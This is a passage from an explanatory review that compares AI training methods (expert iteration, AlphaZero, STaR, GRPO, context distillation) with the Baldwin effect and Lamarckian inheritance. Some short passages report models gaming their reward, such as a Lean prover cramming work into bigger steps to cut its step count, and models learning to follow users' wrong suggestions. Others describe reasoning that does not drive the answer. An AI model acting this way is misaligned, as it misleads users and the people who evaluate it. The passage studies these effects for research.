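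These results qualify Hinton and Nowlan's view that a better learning procedure would only strengthen the case for the Baldwin effect. They had used random guessing for simplicity. A better procedure would strengthen the early phase, since more of the partly correct genotypes would succeed, but it could weaken the later phase, which depends on learning being slow enough to favour genotypes that need less of it. By the same reasoning, training that rewards right answers without penalizing long reasoning would favour models that can reason their way to the answer, but would put little pressure on them to need less reasoning.

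Turney built a variant in which both phases are easy to see. Each organism has to answer 32 yes-or-no questions, and scores only if it gets all of them right. For each question, one gene sets its inborn answer and another sets the strength of the instinct, which is how often it follows that answer when it conflicts with what it learned. Learning has a disadvantage because some of the lessons are wrong. When 1% are wrong, an organism that relies only on learning has an expected fitness of 0.73, compared with 1.00 for one that relies on correct instincts.

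In one experiment, Turney started the population with strong but random instincts, at an average strength of 0.86. No organism scored for 558 generations, while chance reduced the average strength to 0.66. Then one organism succeeded, and selection for learning helped bring the strength down to 0.59. By that time most of the inborn answers were correct, and selection began to favour relying on them. The average strength over the last 1,000 of 10,000 generations was 0.81. When only 0.1% of the lessons were wrong, learning was so nearly perfect that instinct could improve little on it. The strength never recovered and ended at 0.53, close to the 0.5 that chance alone would produce.

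### How much did learning help?

Hinton and Nowlan reported that evolution without learning never solved the problem. Fontanari and Santos estimate that, from the same starting population, it would succeed completely in about one run in 10 million. They extrapolated this rate from easier cases, in which more of the genes were correct at the start. Compared with the 16.7% success rate with learning, their estimate suggests that learning makes success about a million times more likely.

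The comparison depends heavily on the starting population. For an organism that cannot learn, a ? is as useless as a 0, so three quarters of its genes are wrong on average. A more natural population without learning would have no ?s and equal numbers of 1s and 0s. A perfect organism would then be about a million times more common in the first generation, since $(1/2)^{20}$ is $2^{20}$ times $(1/4)^{20}$. Santos, Szathmáry and Fontanari (2014) ran that version in *Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution*.

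| Starting alleles | Guesses allowed | Runs in which all 20 genes became 1 | Average generations in those runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% 1, 25% 0, 50% ? | 1,000 | 16.7% | 2,026 |
| 25% 1, 25% 0, 50% ? | No learning | About 1 in 10 million (extrapolated) | – |
| 50% 1, 50% 0 | No learning | 17.2% | 174 |

By this measure, the population without learning did just as well and finished much sooner. Santos and colleagues also found an error in Hinton and Nowlan's explanation of why such a population should fail. Hinton and Nowlan had argued that mating would break up any perfect genotype that appeared, leaving it with fewer than one perfect child on average. But a perfect organism has 20 times the normal fitness, so it passes the first part of its genes to about 20 children. The other parent supplies the rest, which has a ½ chance of being correct if it is one gene long, ¼ if it is two, and so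 on. Averaged over the 19 possible cuts, the chance is about 1 in 19, which gives slightly more than one perfect child. The organism also passes the second part of its genes to about 20 other children, so the total is about two, and perfect genotypes multiply quickly once one exists.

Fitness is another measure of success, besides complete assimilation. When a population without learning fails to find the perfect genotype, every organism stays at fitness 1. In all 20 of Harvey's runs with learning, the population ended with about four ?s or fewer, which corresponds to a fitness of about 19.7 or more. Learning made it very likely that the population would end up performing the behaviour, but no more likely than in the 50–50 population that the behaviour would become fully inborn.

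Hinton and Nowlan also suggested that a single guess can help evolution almost as much as a new organism. Santos and colleagues estimated that it takes about ten guesses to match one organism, since a million guesses per generation achieved roughly what 100,000 organisms without learning would. Learning is still more efficient at that ratio if, as Hinton and Nowlan assume, a guess takes far less time and energy than producing an organism.

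### Where the effect can be expected

Houghton's own simulation replaces learning with cooperation. It has 1,024 agents, each with 20 genes that are either 1 or 0, placed in random groups of four. A group succeeds if, for every gene, at least one member has a 1. The simulation reshuffles unsuccessful groups until the end of a 20-step lifetime, and agents whose groups succeed early are more likely to become parents. The average number of 1s per agent rose quickly from 6 to 16, then slowly towards 20. Without cooperation, the population did not find the solution.

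The slope that guides evolution can therefore come from anything that gives a partly correct genotype some value, not only from learning. Houghton's simulation also slows down near the end for the same reason as the original. When each agent has 16 correct genes, a group already succeeds 97% of the time, so there is little to gain from the last four. In another version, Houghton gave agents with all 20 correct genes an extra advantage, and the average number of correct genes rose rapidly to 20. Assimilation was completed only when being born with the whole solution was noticeably more advantageous than getting it with help.

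Hinton and Nowlan wrote that the effect matters only where evolution would have great difficulty finding the solution without learning. Their own problem, with a single spike of fitness on a flat plain, was an extreme case that they called unrealistic. If natural problems usually have gentle slopes already, evolution can climb them without learning, and the Baldwin effect is of little interest. They left open which kind of problem is typical in nature. Evolution's success does not settle the question, because learning may have created the slopes that evolution climbed.

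The simulation makes other generous assumptions. Each connection has its own gene, the right answer never changes, and the organisms can recognise the correct setting when they reach it. Hinton and Nowlan concede that this ability to recognise the answer has to evolve before the Baldwin effect can begin. When a language model trains on its own solutions, the checker often has to supply that ability.

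There is little evidence of the Baldwin effect in real organisms, and in 2014 Santos and colleagues knew of no clear case. The best candidate was a population of dark-eyed juncos, a small North American songbird, that had recently colonised coastal California. Flexibility in the length of their breeding season seems to have helped them settle there, which fits the early phase of the effect, but nobody had shown that the new length had become genetically fixed.

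Turney conjectures that the Baldwin effect can arise wherever two linked searches run at once, an inner one for a solution and an outer one for a better starting point, even if the outer search is not evolution. Turney did not test this, but training a model that also reasons or searches has that structure. If the conjecture holds, such training could be read as Baldwinian even without a breeding population of models, provided that the outer search responds only to how well the inner search went.

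## Expert iteration: copying the results of tree search

The programs that taught themselves Go and chess also combine an inner search with an outer process, but here the outer process receives the moves that the search found as well as a score, and it trains a neural network to play those moves without searching. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, called this method *expert iteration*. A fast network, the "apprentice", learns to imitate a slow tree search, the "expert".

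### How the loop works

Each round has four steps:

1. The network plays games against itself to produce a varied set of positions.
2. In each position, a tree search guided by the network looks for a better move than the network would play at once.
3. Gradient descent trains the network to match what the search found.
4. The improved network guides the search in the next round.

The usual choice is *Monte Carlo tree search*, which simulates thousands of continuations from the current position. At each point in a simulation it takes the move with the highest score. In position $s$, the score of move $a$ is

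$$\frac{r(s,a)}{n(s,a)} + c\sqrt{\frac{\log n(s)}{n(s,a)}} + w\,\frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{n(s,a)+1}$$

Here $n(s)$ is the number of simulations that have passed through the position, $n(s,a)$ is the number that continued with move $a$, and $r(s,a)$ is the total reward from the simulations that continued with $a$. The first term is the move's average result. The second favours moves that the search has rarely tried. The third is a bonus for moves to which the network gives a high probability, and it shrinks as the move is tried more often. Anthony and colleagues set $w$ to 100, so a move with a probability of 0.5 starts with a bonus of 50, which falls to 0.5 after 99 tries. The network therefore largely determines which moves the search tries first, and the simulated results matter more later.

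When the simulations are finished, the search plays the move it tried most often. For training, Anthony and colleagues kept the whole distribution of tries, $q(a \mid s) = n(s,a)/n(s)$, and used the loss

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_a q(a \mid s)\,\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

This loss is lowest when the network's probabilities equal the search's. Suppose a position has three legal moves, and the network gives them probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5%. The search spends 1,500 simulations on the first, 500 on the second and 8,000 on the third, which turns out to be the strongest. The search's probabilities $q$ are therefore 15%, 5% and 80%. A gradient step changes the three logits in proportion to $q - \pi_\theta$, which is −0.55, −0.20 and +0.75. This is the imitation step described earlier, with the search's distribution in place of a single right answer.

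Training on the full distribution keeps information that the chosen move alone leaves out. If the search splits its simulations 5,100 to 4,900 between two equally good moves, training on only the chosen move treats the other as a mistake, while the distribution shows that they are nearly equal. This also helps the next search, which uses the network's probabilities for every move, including those the last search rejected.

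### The Hex experiments

In the board game Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of hexagonal cells, each trying to connect one pair of opposite sides. Anthony and colleagues used a 9×9 board and first tested the imitation step by itself. Their expert was a tree search that used no network and ran 10,000 simulations per move. The apprentice networks learned from 100,000 of its moves. An apprentice trained on the search's full distribution over moves failed to predict its chosen move 47.7% of the time. One trained only on the chosen moves had a similar error rate, 47.0%, but was 50 Elo points weaker. (A player rated 200 Elo points higher wins about 75% of games.) Training on another 300,000 moves added 120 points to the stronger network, which then won 87 of 162 games against the search it had imitated, without doing any search itself.

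The search guided by this network beat the plain version in 97% of games. Using the network halved the search's speed, but this mattered little, since a plain search with twice as many simulations won only 56% of games against the original plain search.

The team then compared the full loop with REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning method that plays without search and makes moves from won games more probable. Both methods started from the same network, and the team averaged the results over five runs. For the same number of network evaluations, expert iteration produced stronger networks, and they improved steadily from round to round. This fits the earlier point that content carries more information than payoff, since expert iteration learns from content and REINFORCE learns from payoff. The search also explores moves that REINFORCE might never try, which may account for part of the difference.

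In a longer run, the network also learned to predict the winner, and the training data grew to about 8 million moves. The resulting program won 75.3% of games against MoHex 1.0, a former computer champion, when both ran 10,000 simulations per move. It won 59.3% when MoHex ran ten times as many.

### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

DeepMind developed the same loop independently. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that started from random weights and learned without any human games. Its network produces move probabilities and a value $v$, which predicts who will win. The loss for one position is

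$$(z - v)^2 \;-\; \sum_a q(a \mid s)\,\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) \;+\; k\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term trains $v$ to match the game's result $z$, which is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The middle term is the loss from the Hex experiments, and the last discourages large weights. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, with 1,600 simulations per move. It then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

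AlphaGo Zero also selected among networks. Each new network played 400 games against the best one so far and began generating the training games only if it won more than 55% of them. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a more general version for chess, shogi and Go that dropped this test and kept updating one network. AlphaZero still won 28 games and drew 72 against Stockfish, a champion chess program. Copying the search's results was therefore enough to drive the improvement without selection among networks.

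### How much the network inherits

Playing the network without search shows how much of the program's skill is in the weights. After DeepMind trained a larger version of AlphaGo Zero for 40 days, the network alone had a rating of 3,055. AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 using search on 176 graphics processors, had a rating of 3,144. The AlphaGo Zero network had started with random moves, so it had inherited a great deal, but with five seconds of search per move its rating rose to 5,185.

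In *Policy Gradient Search*, Anthony, Nishihara and colleagues (2019) measured how much ordinary tree search, at 800 simulations per move, added to the strength of two Hex networks at several stages of training. They trained one network by expert iteration, using their own search method that stores no tree, and the other by a version of AlphaZero. The last column converts these gains into approximate win rates using the standard Elo formula.

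| Network | Lead of tree search over the bare network (Elo) | Games the bare network would win |
|---|---|---|
| 9×9 Hex, treeless search, epoch 10 of 450 | 481 | 6% |
| 9×9 Hex, treeless search, epoch 230 | 244 | 20% |
| 9×9 Hex, treeless search, epoch 450 | 171 | 27% |
| 9×9 Hex, AlphaZero version, end of training | 123 | 33% |
| 13×13 Hex, AlphaZero version, end of training | 269 | 18% |
| Go, AlphaGo Zero after 40 days | 2,130 | about 1 in 200,000 |

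The gap narrows with training and is wider on a larger board. On a small board, it may narrow partly because play is approaching perfection, so search can improve it only a little.

The gap measures how much the program still has to work out afresh for each move, and it can be wide even when the network has learned most of what earlier searches found. Whenever the network improves, the search it guides improves too, so the results it is trained to copy keep getting better. In the original Hex experiments, late networks without search comfortably beat early versions with search. The comparison in Go also puts the network at a disadvantage, because it trained on searches of about 0.4 seconds and the test allowed five.

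In some tasks, search adds little once the network is trained. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) tested a successor called MuZero on 57 Atari games in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*. It played well even when it chose moves from the network alone, and more than about 100 simulations per move brought no further gain. They concluded that the network had "learned to internalise the benefits of search". In Go, however, MuZero kept improving with longer searches.

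In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) estimated that in 9×9 Hex, a tenfold increase in training computation could replace about a fifteenfold increase in search computation during play, until no lookahead remained.

### Theorem proving and program synthesis

Formal mathematics still uses the loop from the earlier game programs. A program writes proofs in a language such as Lean, which checks every step. The steps, called tactics, take the place of moves. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, which DeepMind modelled on AlphaZero. Together with a separate geometry program, AlphaProof solved four of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (Google DeepMind, 2024). *Scaling up Multi-Turn Off-Policy RL and Multi-Agent Tree Search for LLM Step-Provers* (2025)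 describes BFS-Prover-V2, which runs about 10 million tree searches in each round of expert iteration.

Tree search no longer leads on the standard benchmark, MiniF2F. In *NanoProof*, Kripner and Straka (2026) report 50.8% for their small open system, which follows AlphaProof's design, and cite 99.6% for a large language model that writes proofs as text. They consider it an open question how the two approaches compare with equal compute. Their system also edits what the network inherits by removing unnecessary steps from proofs before training on them. In one typical run, this shortened 59% of proofs longer than one step.

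Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *REAP*, trained a Lean prover through five stages of the loop and examined how its searches changed. Its score on MiniF2F rose from 62.3% to 79.9%. On the 151 problems it could solve at all three points compared, the average proof shrank from 21.7 steps before training to 11.2 near the end and 5.2 after it. Proofs got shorter partly because the prover chose better intermediate results, but the steps also got bigger. The typical step grew from 19 characters to 66 and took Lean more than three times as long to run. Training had rewarded proofs with few steps, regardless of what each step contained, so some of the work moved from the search into the individual steps.

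The loop can copy only what the search finds, so it stalls on problems where successes are rare. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) notes this difficulty in theorem proving. One remedy is to learn from failures as well. In *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis*, Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer (2025) built a system called SOAR for ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles about how one grid of coloured cells becomes another. A language model writes thousands of candidate programs and revises the promising ones, and the researchers then fine-tune it on the results. If a program rotates the grid when the puzzle called for a reflection, SOAR relabels it as a correct solution to a rotation puzzle. After several rounds, SOAR's models together solved 52% of the public test puzzles. Relabelling depends on copying content, because selection by payoff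 would discard the failed program.

### Applying the four conditions

Expert iteration is the strongest case for the Lamarckian reading. The search finds moves that the bare network would not have chosen, which satisfies acquisition. The training target is the search's own distribution over moves, which satisfies content. AlphaGo Zero's loss also includes the game's result, as a target for the network to predict rather than a score for choosing among networks. Each gradient step moves the policy towards the search's distribution, which satisfies direction. The network then plays better without searching, which satisfies retention, though the rating gaps show that retention can be far from complete.

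### Are the search and the network one system?

One objection is that nothing passes between generations, because the search and the network are parts of one system. The search relies on the network throughout, and AlphaGo Zero used both in its matches. On this view, training resembles a chess player turning careful calculation into habit, which is learning within a lifetime.

In the Hex program, however, Anthony and colleagues reset the network's weights at each round and retrained it on the search's results, so those results were the only link between the old weights and the new. This separates the generations more sharply than biology does, since a child receives its parents' genes directly. AlphaZero's generations are less distinct because it continually adjusts the same weights. Even so, the weights outlast the game while the search tree doesn't, and anyone can find out what the network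 has learned from the search by switching the search off.

The entire training run can still be called one lifetime, in which case the loop involves no inheritance. But then all training would count as learning within a lifetime, and this would obscure the difference between what the program has to work out each time and what it can do immediately.

### A discovery or an average?

A more serious objection is that the network inherits an average over many positions rather than any particular discovery. Jones points out that search has to optimise for only one position, while training has to optimise for all of them together. Suppose the network can't tell ten positions apart. In nine, the search chooses move A, and in the tenth it finds a brilliant move B. The loss is lowest when the network gives A a probability of 90% and B 10%. Without search, a network that plays its most probable move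 will then play A in all ten positions, including the one where the search found B.

But Lamarck's giraffe also passes on the cumulative effect of many stretches rather than any single one, much as the network inherits a tendency that many searches have in common. B also still has some influence. With the Hex program's settings, a probability of 10% gives B a starting bonus of 10 in the next search, compared with 0.1 for a probability of 0.1%. The search will therefore find B sooner, even though the network on its own doesn't play it.

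Particular discoveries can also survive averaging if they come up often. Corner sequences occur in almost every game of Go, and Silver and colleagues tracked which ones AlphaGo Zero played most. After 10 hours of training it favoured a weak corner move. By 47 hours it favoured a sequence that professionals also play, and later it preferred a new variation. These games used search, so they don't show exactly what the network alone had learned, but they show specific sequences becoming common and then being replaced by others.

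By contrast, the program learned ladders surprisingly late. A ladder is a chain of captures that can run across the whole board, and human beginners learn about it early. Whether it works can depend on a single distant stone, so two positions that look almost identical may need opposite moves. Averaging probably does the most harm in cases like this, and the program has to keep searching until the network can tell the positions apart.

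## Self-taught reasoning: inheritance or selection?

In the programs for Hex and Go, a separate search procedure could find moves the network would hardly ever have played. A language model that trains on its own reasoning has no such procedure. Its chains of thought are samples from the same policy that training then changes, so it is less clear that the model acquires anything before passing it on. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) introduced the "Self-Taught Reasoner", which set the pattern for this kind of training, and credited expert iteration as an inspiration.

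### The STaR loop

STaR needs a pretrained language model, a large set of questions with known answers but no worked solutions, and about ten worked examples. Each round has five steps:

1. The model reads the worked examples and a question, then writes a chain of thought and an answer.
2. A program compares the answer with the known one and keeps the chain of thought if they match.
3. If they don't match, the model gets the question again with the correct answer as a hint, and writes a justification. The program keeps this too if it ends in the correct answer.
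4. The researchers remove the hints and fine-tune the model on everything they kept.
5. The fine-tuned model attempts the questions in the next round.

The rounds continue until the model stops improving. Without the hints, the model would learn nothing from the questions it fails, and progress would end once it stopped solving new ones. In one worked example for the hint step, the question is where you put your grapes just before checking out. The hint marks "grocery cart" as correct, and the justification is that the answer should be a place where groceries go before the checkout, so a grocery cart makes the most sense. The model writes similar justifications for new questions, and they go into the training set as if the model had produced them without hints.

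Each round fine-tunes the original model again, not the latest version, much as the Hex program reset its weights.

Zelikman and colleagues used GPT-J, a 6-billion-weight model. After 16 rounds, it added numbers of one to five digits correctly 89.5% of the time, compared with 76.3% for a version trained on 10,000 sums without worked steps. They also tested it on CommonsenseQA, which has five-option questions about everyday knowledge, and GSM8K, which has school math word problems.

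| Test | Worked examples in the prompt, no training | Training on answers alone | STaR without hints | STaR with hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 36.6% | 60.0% | 68.8% | 72.5% |
| GSM8K | 3.1% | 5.8% | 10.1% | 10.7% |

GPT-3, a model about 30 times larger, scored 73.0% on CommonsenseQA after training on the answers alone. These scores are now only of historical interest, since leading models can solve school word problems easily.

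The hints mattered most in arithmetic. GPT-J began with less than 1% accuracy on two-digit sums and reached 32% after one round with hints. It then improved on sums of several lengths at once, whereas without hints it usually had to master one length before making progress on the next. On GSM8K, the hint step supplied only 0.5% of the training questions and made little difference.

### What came after STaR

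Researchers still use this loop and compare new methods with it. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, describe the field as a cycle in which a model gathers data, selects from it, trains on it and starts again. *Think, Prune, Train, Improve* (2025) uses a simple version that fine-tunes a model on its own correct solutions. *EpiCaR* (2026) uses STaR as its main iterative baseline and notes that it often harms calibration, meaning the model's confidence becomes a worse guide to whether it is right. V-STaR, a descendant of STaR, uses the wrong solutions that STaR discards to help train a verifier, which improved accuracy by 4% to 17% on common coding and mathematics tests, according to *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025).

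The main method of this kind today is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer. The usual algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of outputs for each question. It subtracts the group's average reward from each output's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes outputs with above-average rewards more probable and those with below-average rewards less probable.

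In *RL in Name Only?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) argue that GRPO amounts to repeated fine-tuning on filtered samples, with failures used as negative examples, if rewards depend only on whether the answer is right and every token in an output gets equal credit. In their tests on GSM8K and the Countdown number puzzle, this kind of fine-tuning performed about as well as GRPO.

### The case for selection

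Apart from the hint step, STaR trains a model only on solutions that the model wrote unaided, keeping the successes and discarding the failures. One could therefore say that STaR only selects among variants the model already produces, and that no acquired trait enters the weights.

A short derivation makes this objection precise. Let $y$ be a whole output, including the chain of thought and the answer, and let the reward $R(y)$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The model's success rate on question $x$ is

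$$p = \sum_y R(y)\,\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Reinforcement learning that uses only this reward aims to raise $p$, so its expected update follows the gradient of $p$. The gradient of a logarithm is the gradient of the quantity divided by the quantity itself, which gives

$$\nabla_\theta\, p = \sum_y R(y)\,\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = p \times \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big|\,R(y)=1\big]$$

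Wrong outputs have zero reward, so they add nothing to the sum. Each correct output contributes its imitation update, weighted by that output's probability. These weights add up to the success rate $p$, so the expected reward-only update is $p$ times the average imitation update on successful samples.

Zelikman and colleagues had already noted that STaR approximates reinforcement learning in this way. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) and *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) both derive the identity. Davis and Recht conclude that if neither the model nor the engineer can produce a correct answer, no version of the algorithm can make progress.

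In the earlier three-answer example, the right answer, C, had a probability of 3.5%, so the expected reward-only step points in the same direction as the imitation step but is only 3.5% as large. The table shows the probability of C after one step of each method, using the idealised form of GRPO that Davis and Recht analyse.

| Method | Multiplier on the gradient of $p$ | Probability of C after one step |
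|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 1 | 3.7% |
| GRPO | 5.4 | 4.7% |
| Copying a success | 28.5 | 14.4% |

For the same number of samples, copying has no advantage over reward-only updates, although it looks far more powerful. The model first needs a success to copy, and sampling takes about 28 tries on average to find one. If the model makes those tries with the same weights, the expected reward-only updates add up to one full imitation step.

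The methods do differ when a model trains on many questions. Suppose it solves an easy question half the time and a hard one 1% of the time. Reward-only training gives the average success on the easy question 50 times as much weight, while copying weights the two equally. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that dividing the update by the number of successes instead of the number of samples comes close to this equal weighting. On mathematical problems, this change made repeated sampling after training up to 20 times more efficient than with GRPO. Davis and Recht see no general reason to prefer one weighting.

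### When copying saves work

Copying has an advantage only if a search finds the success with less work than plain sampling, and even a crude search can do this. Plain sampling spends most of its 28 tries repeating A and B. A search that never checks the same wrong answer twice finds C in fewer than three checks on average, and a single imitation step then raises C to the same 14.4%.

*GFT* (2026) gives a formula for the possible saving. Imitating a given output $y$ is equivalent to a reward-only update that rewards exactly that output and weights it by $1/\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. For C the weight is 28.5, the average number of samples the model would need to find it. For a proof that the model would write once in a million attempts, the weight is a million. Tree search can find such proofs, so expert iteration is more than a compute-heavy form of sampling. The selection objection is therefore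 much stronger against STaR without hints than against AlphaZero.

### How far the objection goes

The identity holds exactly only for the first gradient step after sampling. STaR takes many steps on the same batch of solutions, and Russo shows that the later steps move the model towards a fixed target, its original policy restricted to successful outputs:

$$\pi_+(y \mid x) = \frac{R(y)\,\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{p}$$

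This target is still a product of selection. Suppose a model solves a problem by one method 15% of the time, by another 5% of the time, and otherwise fails. The target gives the two methods probabilities of 75% and 25%, which keeps their ratio at three to one and adds no new method.

Russo proves that moving exactly to this target never lowers the success rate, but the gain can be tiny. If a model picks each of two options half the time, and they succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, moving to the target raises its success rate from 50% to only 50.005%. Always picking the better option would give 50.5%.

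The selection reading also predicts that training will improve a model's first attempt more than it extends the range of problems the model can solve in many attempts. In the three-answer example, the untrained model already has a 97% chance of finding C within 100 tries, so training can add little to its success rate over 100 tries. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports that an earlier study, Limit-of-RLVR, found this pattern in standard reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. First attempts often improved, but the range of problems the model could solve in many attempts did not grow, and sometimes shrank. The later paper argues that a curriculum can take a model beyond that range. Standard training has trouble doing so because the model never earns a reward on the problems that most need new reasoning.

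Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, connect this kind of training with evolutionary biology directly. They treat all the outputs that a model might write as a population. Let $s$ be the amount of some trait in an output, $T$ its average over the population, and $\omega$ the factor by which training multiplies an output's probability. The change in the average then follows the Price equation, which biologists use for natural selection:

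$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s) + \mathbb{E}[\omega\,\Delta s]$$

The first term, selection, is positive if training favours outputs with the trait. The second, transmission, covers changes in the trait of a given output. A sentence is equally flattering whichever version of the model writes it, so for traits visible in the text, $\Delta s$ is zero and only the selection term remains.

Soubki and colleagues trained a small model on multiple-choice arithmetic in which the user suggested an answer. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was right. When at least half of the suggestions in training were correct, the trained model followed almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test. The selection term closely matched the measured change. Following suggestions had spread because it tended to occur together with success, much as the ? alleles in Hinton and Nowlan's simulation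 spread alongside useful genes.

This result gives the selection objection less support than it seems to. Because $\omega$ is the new probability divided by the old one, the equation holds for any training method, as long as the old policy gave each output a nonzero probability. Language models give almost every text at least a tiny probability, so copying AlphaProof's proofs, or a textbook, would also appear as pure selection. The equation describes how the distribution changed but doesn't show whether the model would ever have produced the text by itself.

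### Trial and error within one chain of thought

A chain of thought can contain a search. A model may try a method, test the result, find that it fails, and go back to try another. The search happens within one context, the counterpart of an organism's lifetime, and may produce an answer that the model would almost never have given immediately.

Suppose a problem takes ten steps, and a model gets each step right half the time. If it never checks its work, about one attempt in 1,024 succeeds. If it notices each mistake immediately and repeats the step, it reaches the answer after an average of 20 steps. An observer sees one successful sample, but without checking, the model would have needed about a thousand attempts on average to produce it. Real models recognise their mistakes less reliably, so checking saves them fewer attempts.

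A chain with corrections in it is still a sample from the policy, so training on the chain as a whole is still selection. But this doesn't rule out acquisition, because every acquired trait is something the genotype could already produce in the right circumstances. Lamarck's giraffes, for example, could stretch before any of them had a longer neck. If that ruled out acquisition, nothing could count as acquired. It is more useful to compare what the policy produces immediately with what it reaches after working on the problem, and reasoning can make that difference large.

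Training on a successful chain meets the content and direction conditions of the Lamarckian test because the update makes the text of that chain more probable. The same is true of reinforcement learning, even when the score is only 1 or 0. The score determines whether and how strongly to reinforce an output, but the gradient is computed from the output itself. Natural selection has no equivalent way of using what an organism has learned to change the genes it passes on.

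The original STaR is a fairly weak example of search within a chain, because its chains were mostly short explanations or columns of addition, with little trial and error. It also involved little selection among rival solutions. The model normally produced only one low-randomness attempt per question, and the filter determined which questions it would learn from. Zelikman and colleagues tried more random sampling as an alternative to hints, but this consistently made the results worse because the model more often reached correct answers through faulty reasoning.

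### What the hint adds

The hint step departs further from plain selection. Without a hint, the model draws its reasoning $r$ from $\pi(r \mid x)$. With the answer $a$ in the context, it would ideally draw from

$$\pi(r \mid x, a) = \frac{\pi(r \mid x)\,\pi(a \mid x, r)}{\pi(a \mid x)}$$

This is the distribution that filtering by the correct answer would produce. A model that used hints in this ideal way would write only what repeated sampling would eventually produce. The hint would make the search faster, and the model might need one attempt where sampling needed 28.

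Real models don't follow this formula exactly. A model given the answer as a hint can work backwards and write a justification that it might almost never write without the hint. Training on that justification with the hint removed can teach the model something that selection among its unaided samples would almost never supply. This step is partly teaching, because the correct answer comes from the dataset, but the model constructs the justification itself. Working backwards can also produce an argument that looks reasonable but would not have led anyone to the answer.

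*Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) applies a similar idea to GRPO. If every attempt in a group fails, the equal rewards provide GRPO with no learning signal, so the method adds attempts guided by a rationale. At a success rate of 3.5%, about 75% of groups of eight fail completely. If guidance raised the success rate to 50%, adding four guided attempts would increase the chance of at least one success from 25% to 95%.

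### A conclusion or a way of reasoning

A model that trains on a solved problem can inherit the conclusion, the method used to reach it, or some of both. In the powers of 7 example, the conclusion is the digit 9, and the method is to look for a repeating cycle.

STaR trains mainly the way of reasoning. Fine-tuning on reasoning $r$ followed by answer $a$ raises

$$\log \pi_\theta(r, a \mid x) = \log \pi_\theta(r \mid x) + \log \pi_\theta(a \mid x, r)$$

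The first term makes the model more likely to reason that way, and the second makes it more likely to draw that answer from the reasoning. Neither term directly trains it to give the answer without reasoning.

A model that still reasons at test time has mainly inherited a way of reasoning. It has to work out the conclusion again each time, so it retains the habit of reasoning more strongly than the conclusion. The results of the original experiments fit this. The versions of GPT-J trained on answers alone, without the reasoning, did worse on all three tasks. In a further experiment, Zelikman and colleagues added longer sums to the training, and the model then solved many sums with nine and ten digits. It had never trained on sums of that length, so it could not have solved them by recalling memorised totals.

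Ways of reasoning can also spread when nobody rewards them directly. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in 2025, earned rewards only for correct answers and the required format. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Quantum Reasoning* (2026) reports that it still developed habits of checking and reflecting on its work, and *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also cites its spontaneous self-reflection. One possible explanation, based on the Price equation, is that training makes checking more common if reasoning chains that include it succeed more often. Samineni and colleagues are more sceptical about the growing length of these chains, which they attribute mainly to the equal division of credit among tokens rather than to better reflection.

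A correct answer doesn't guarantee correct reasoning, and *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) scores the two separately. Suppose half of a model's chains are sound and reach the right answer 90% of the time, while the other half are faulty and guess among five options. Filtering by the answer reduces the faulty share from 50% to 18%. If faulty chains reached the right answer only 1% of the time, as they might on an open-ended question, their share would fall to about 1%. Filtering favours sound reasoning in both cases, but much more faulty reasoning gets into the weights when guessing is easy. Zelikman and colleagues named this as a limitation of STaR, particularly for yes-or-no questions.

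A model can also write out its reasoning without depending on it. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) tests for this by cutting a chain of thought progressively shorter and measuring how much the model's answer probabilities change. If they barely change, the model could have given much the same answer without most of the text, and what it has inherited is closer to a conclusion than to a way of reasoning. The paper finds that rewarding correct answers is not enough to make the answer depend on the reasoning, so it also tries rewarding that dependence.

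## Training the effect of a context into the weights

STaR's hint step removes the hint before fine-tuning, so the model learns to produce the same reasoning without it. The same approach works for any text that improves a model's behaviour, such as an instruction, a few examples or a page of notes. Normally the improvement disappears once the text is no longer in the context. *Context distillation* trains the model to behave as if the text were still there.

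### The original method

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, introduced the method to make a language model act as a helpful assistant. Their context $C$ was a prompt of fourteen conversations in which an assistant is always polite, helpful and accurate. The loss compares the model with the prompt to the model without it:

$$L(\theta) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_0(X \mid C)\,\big\|\,p_\theta(X)\big)$$

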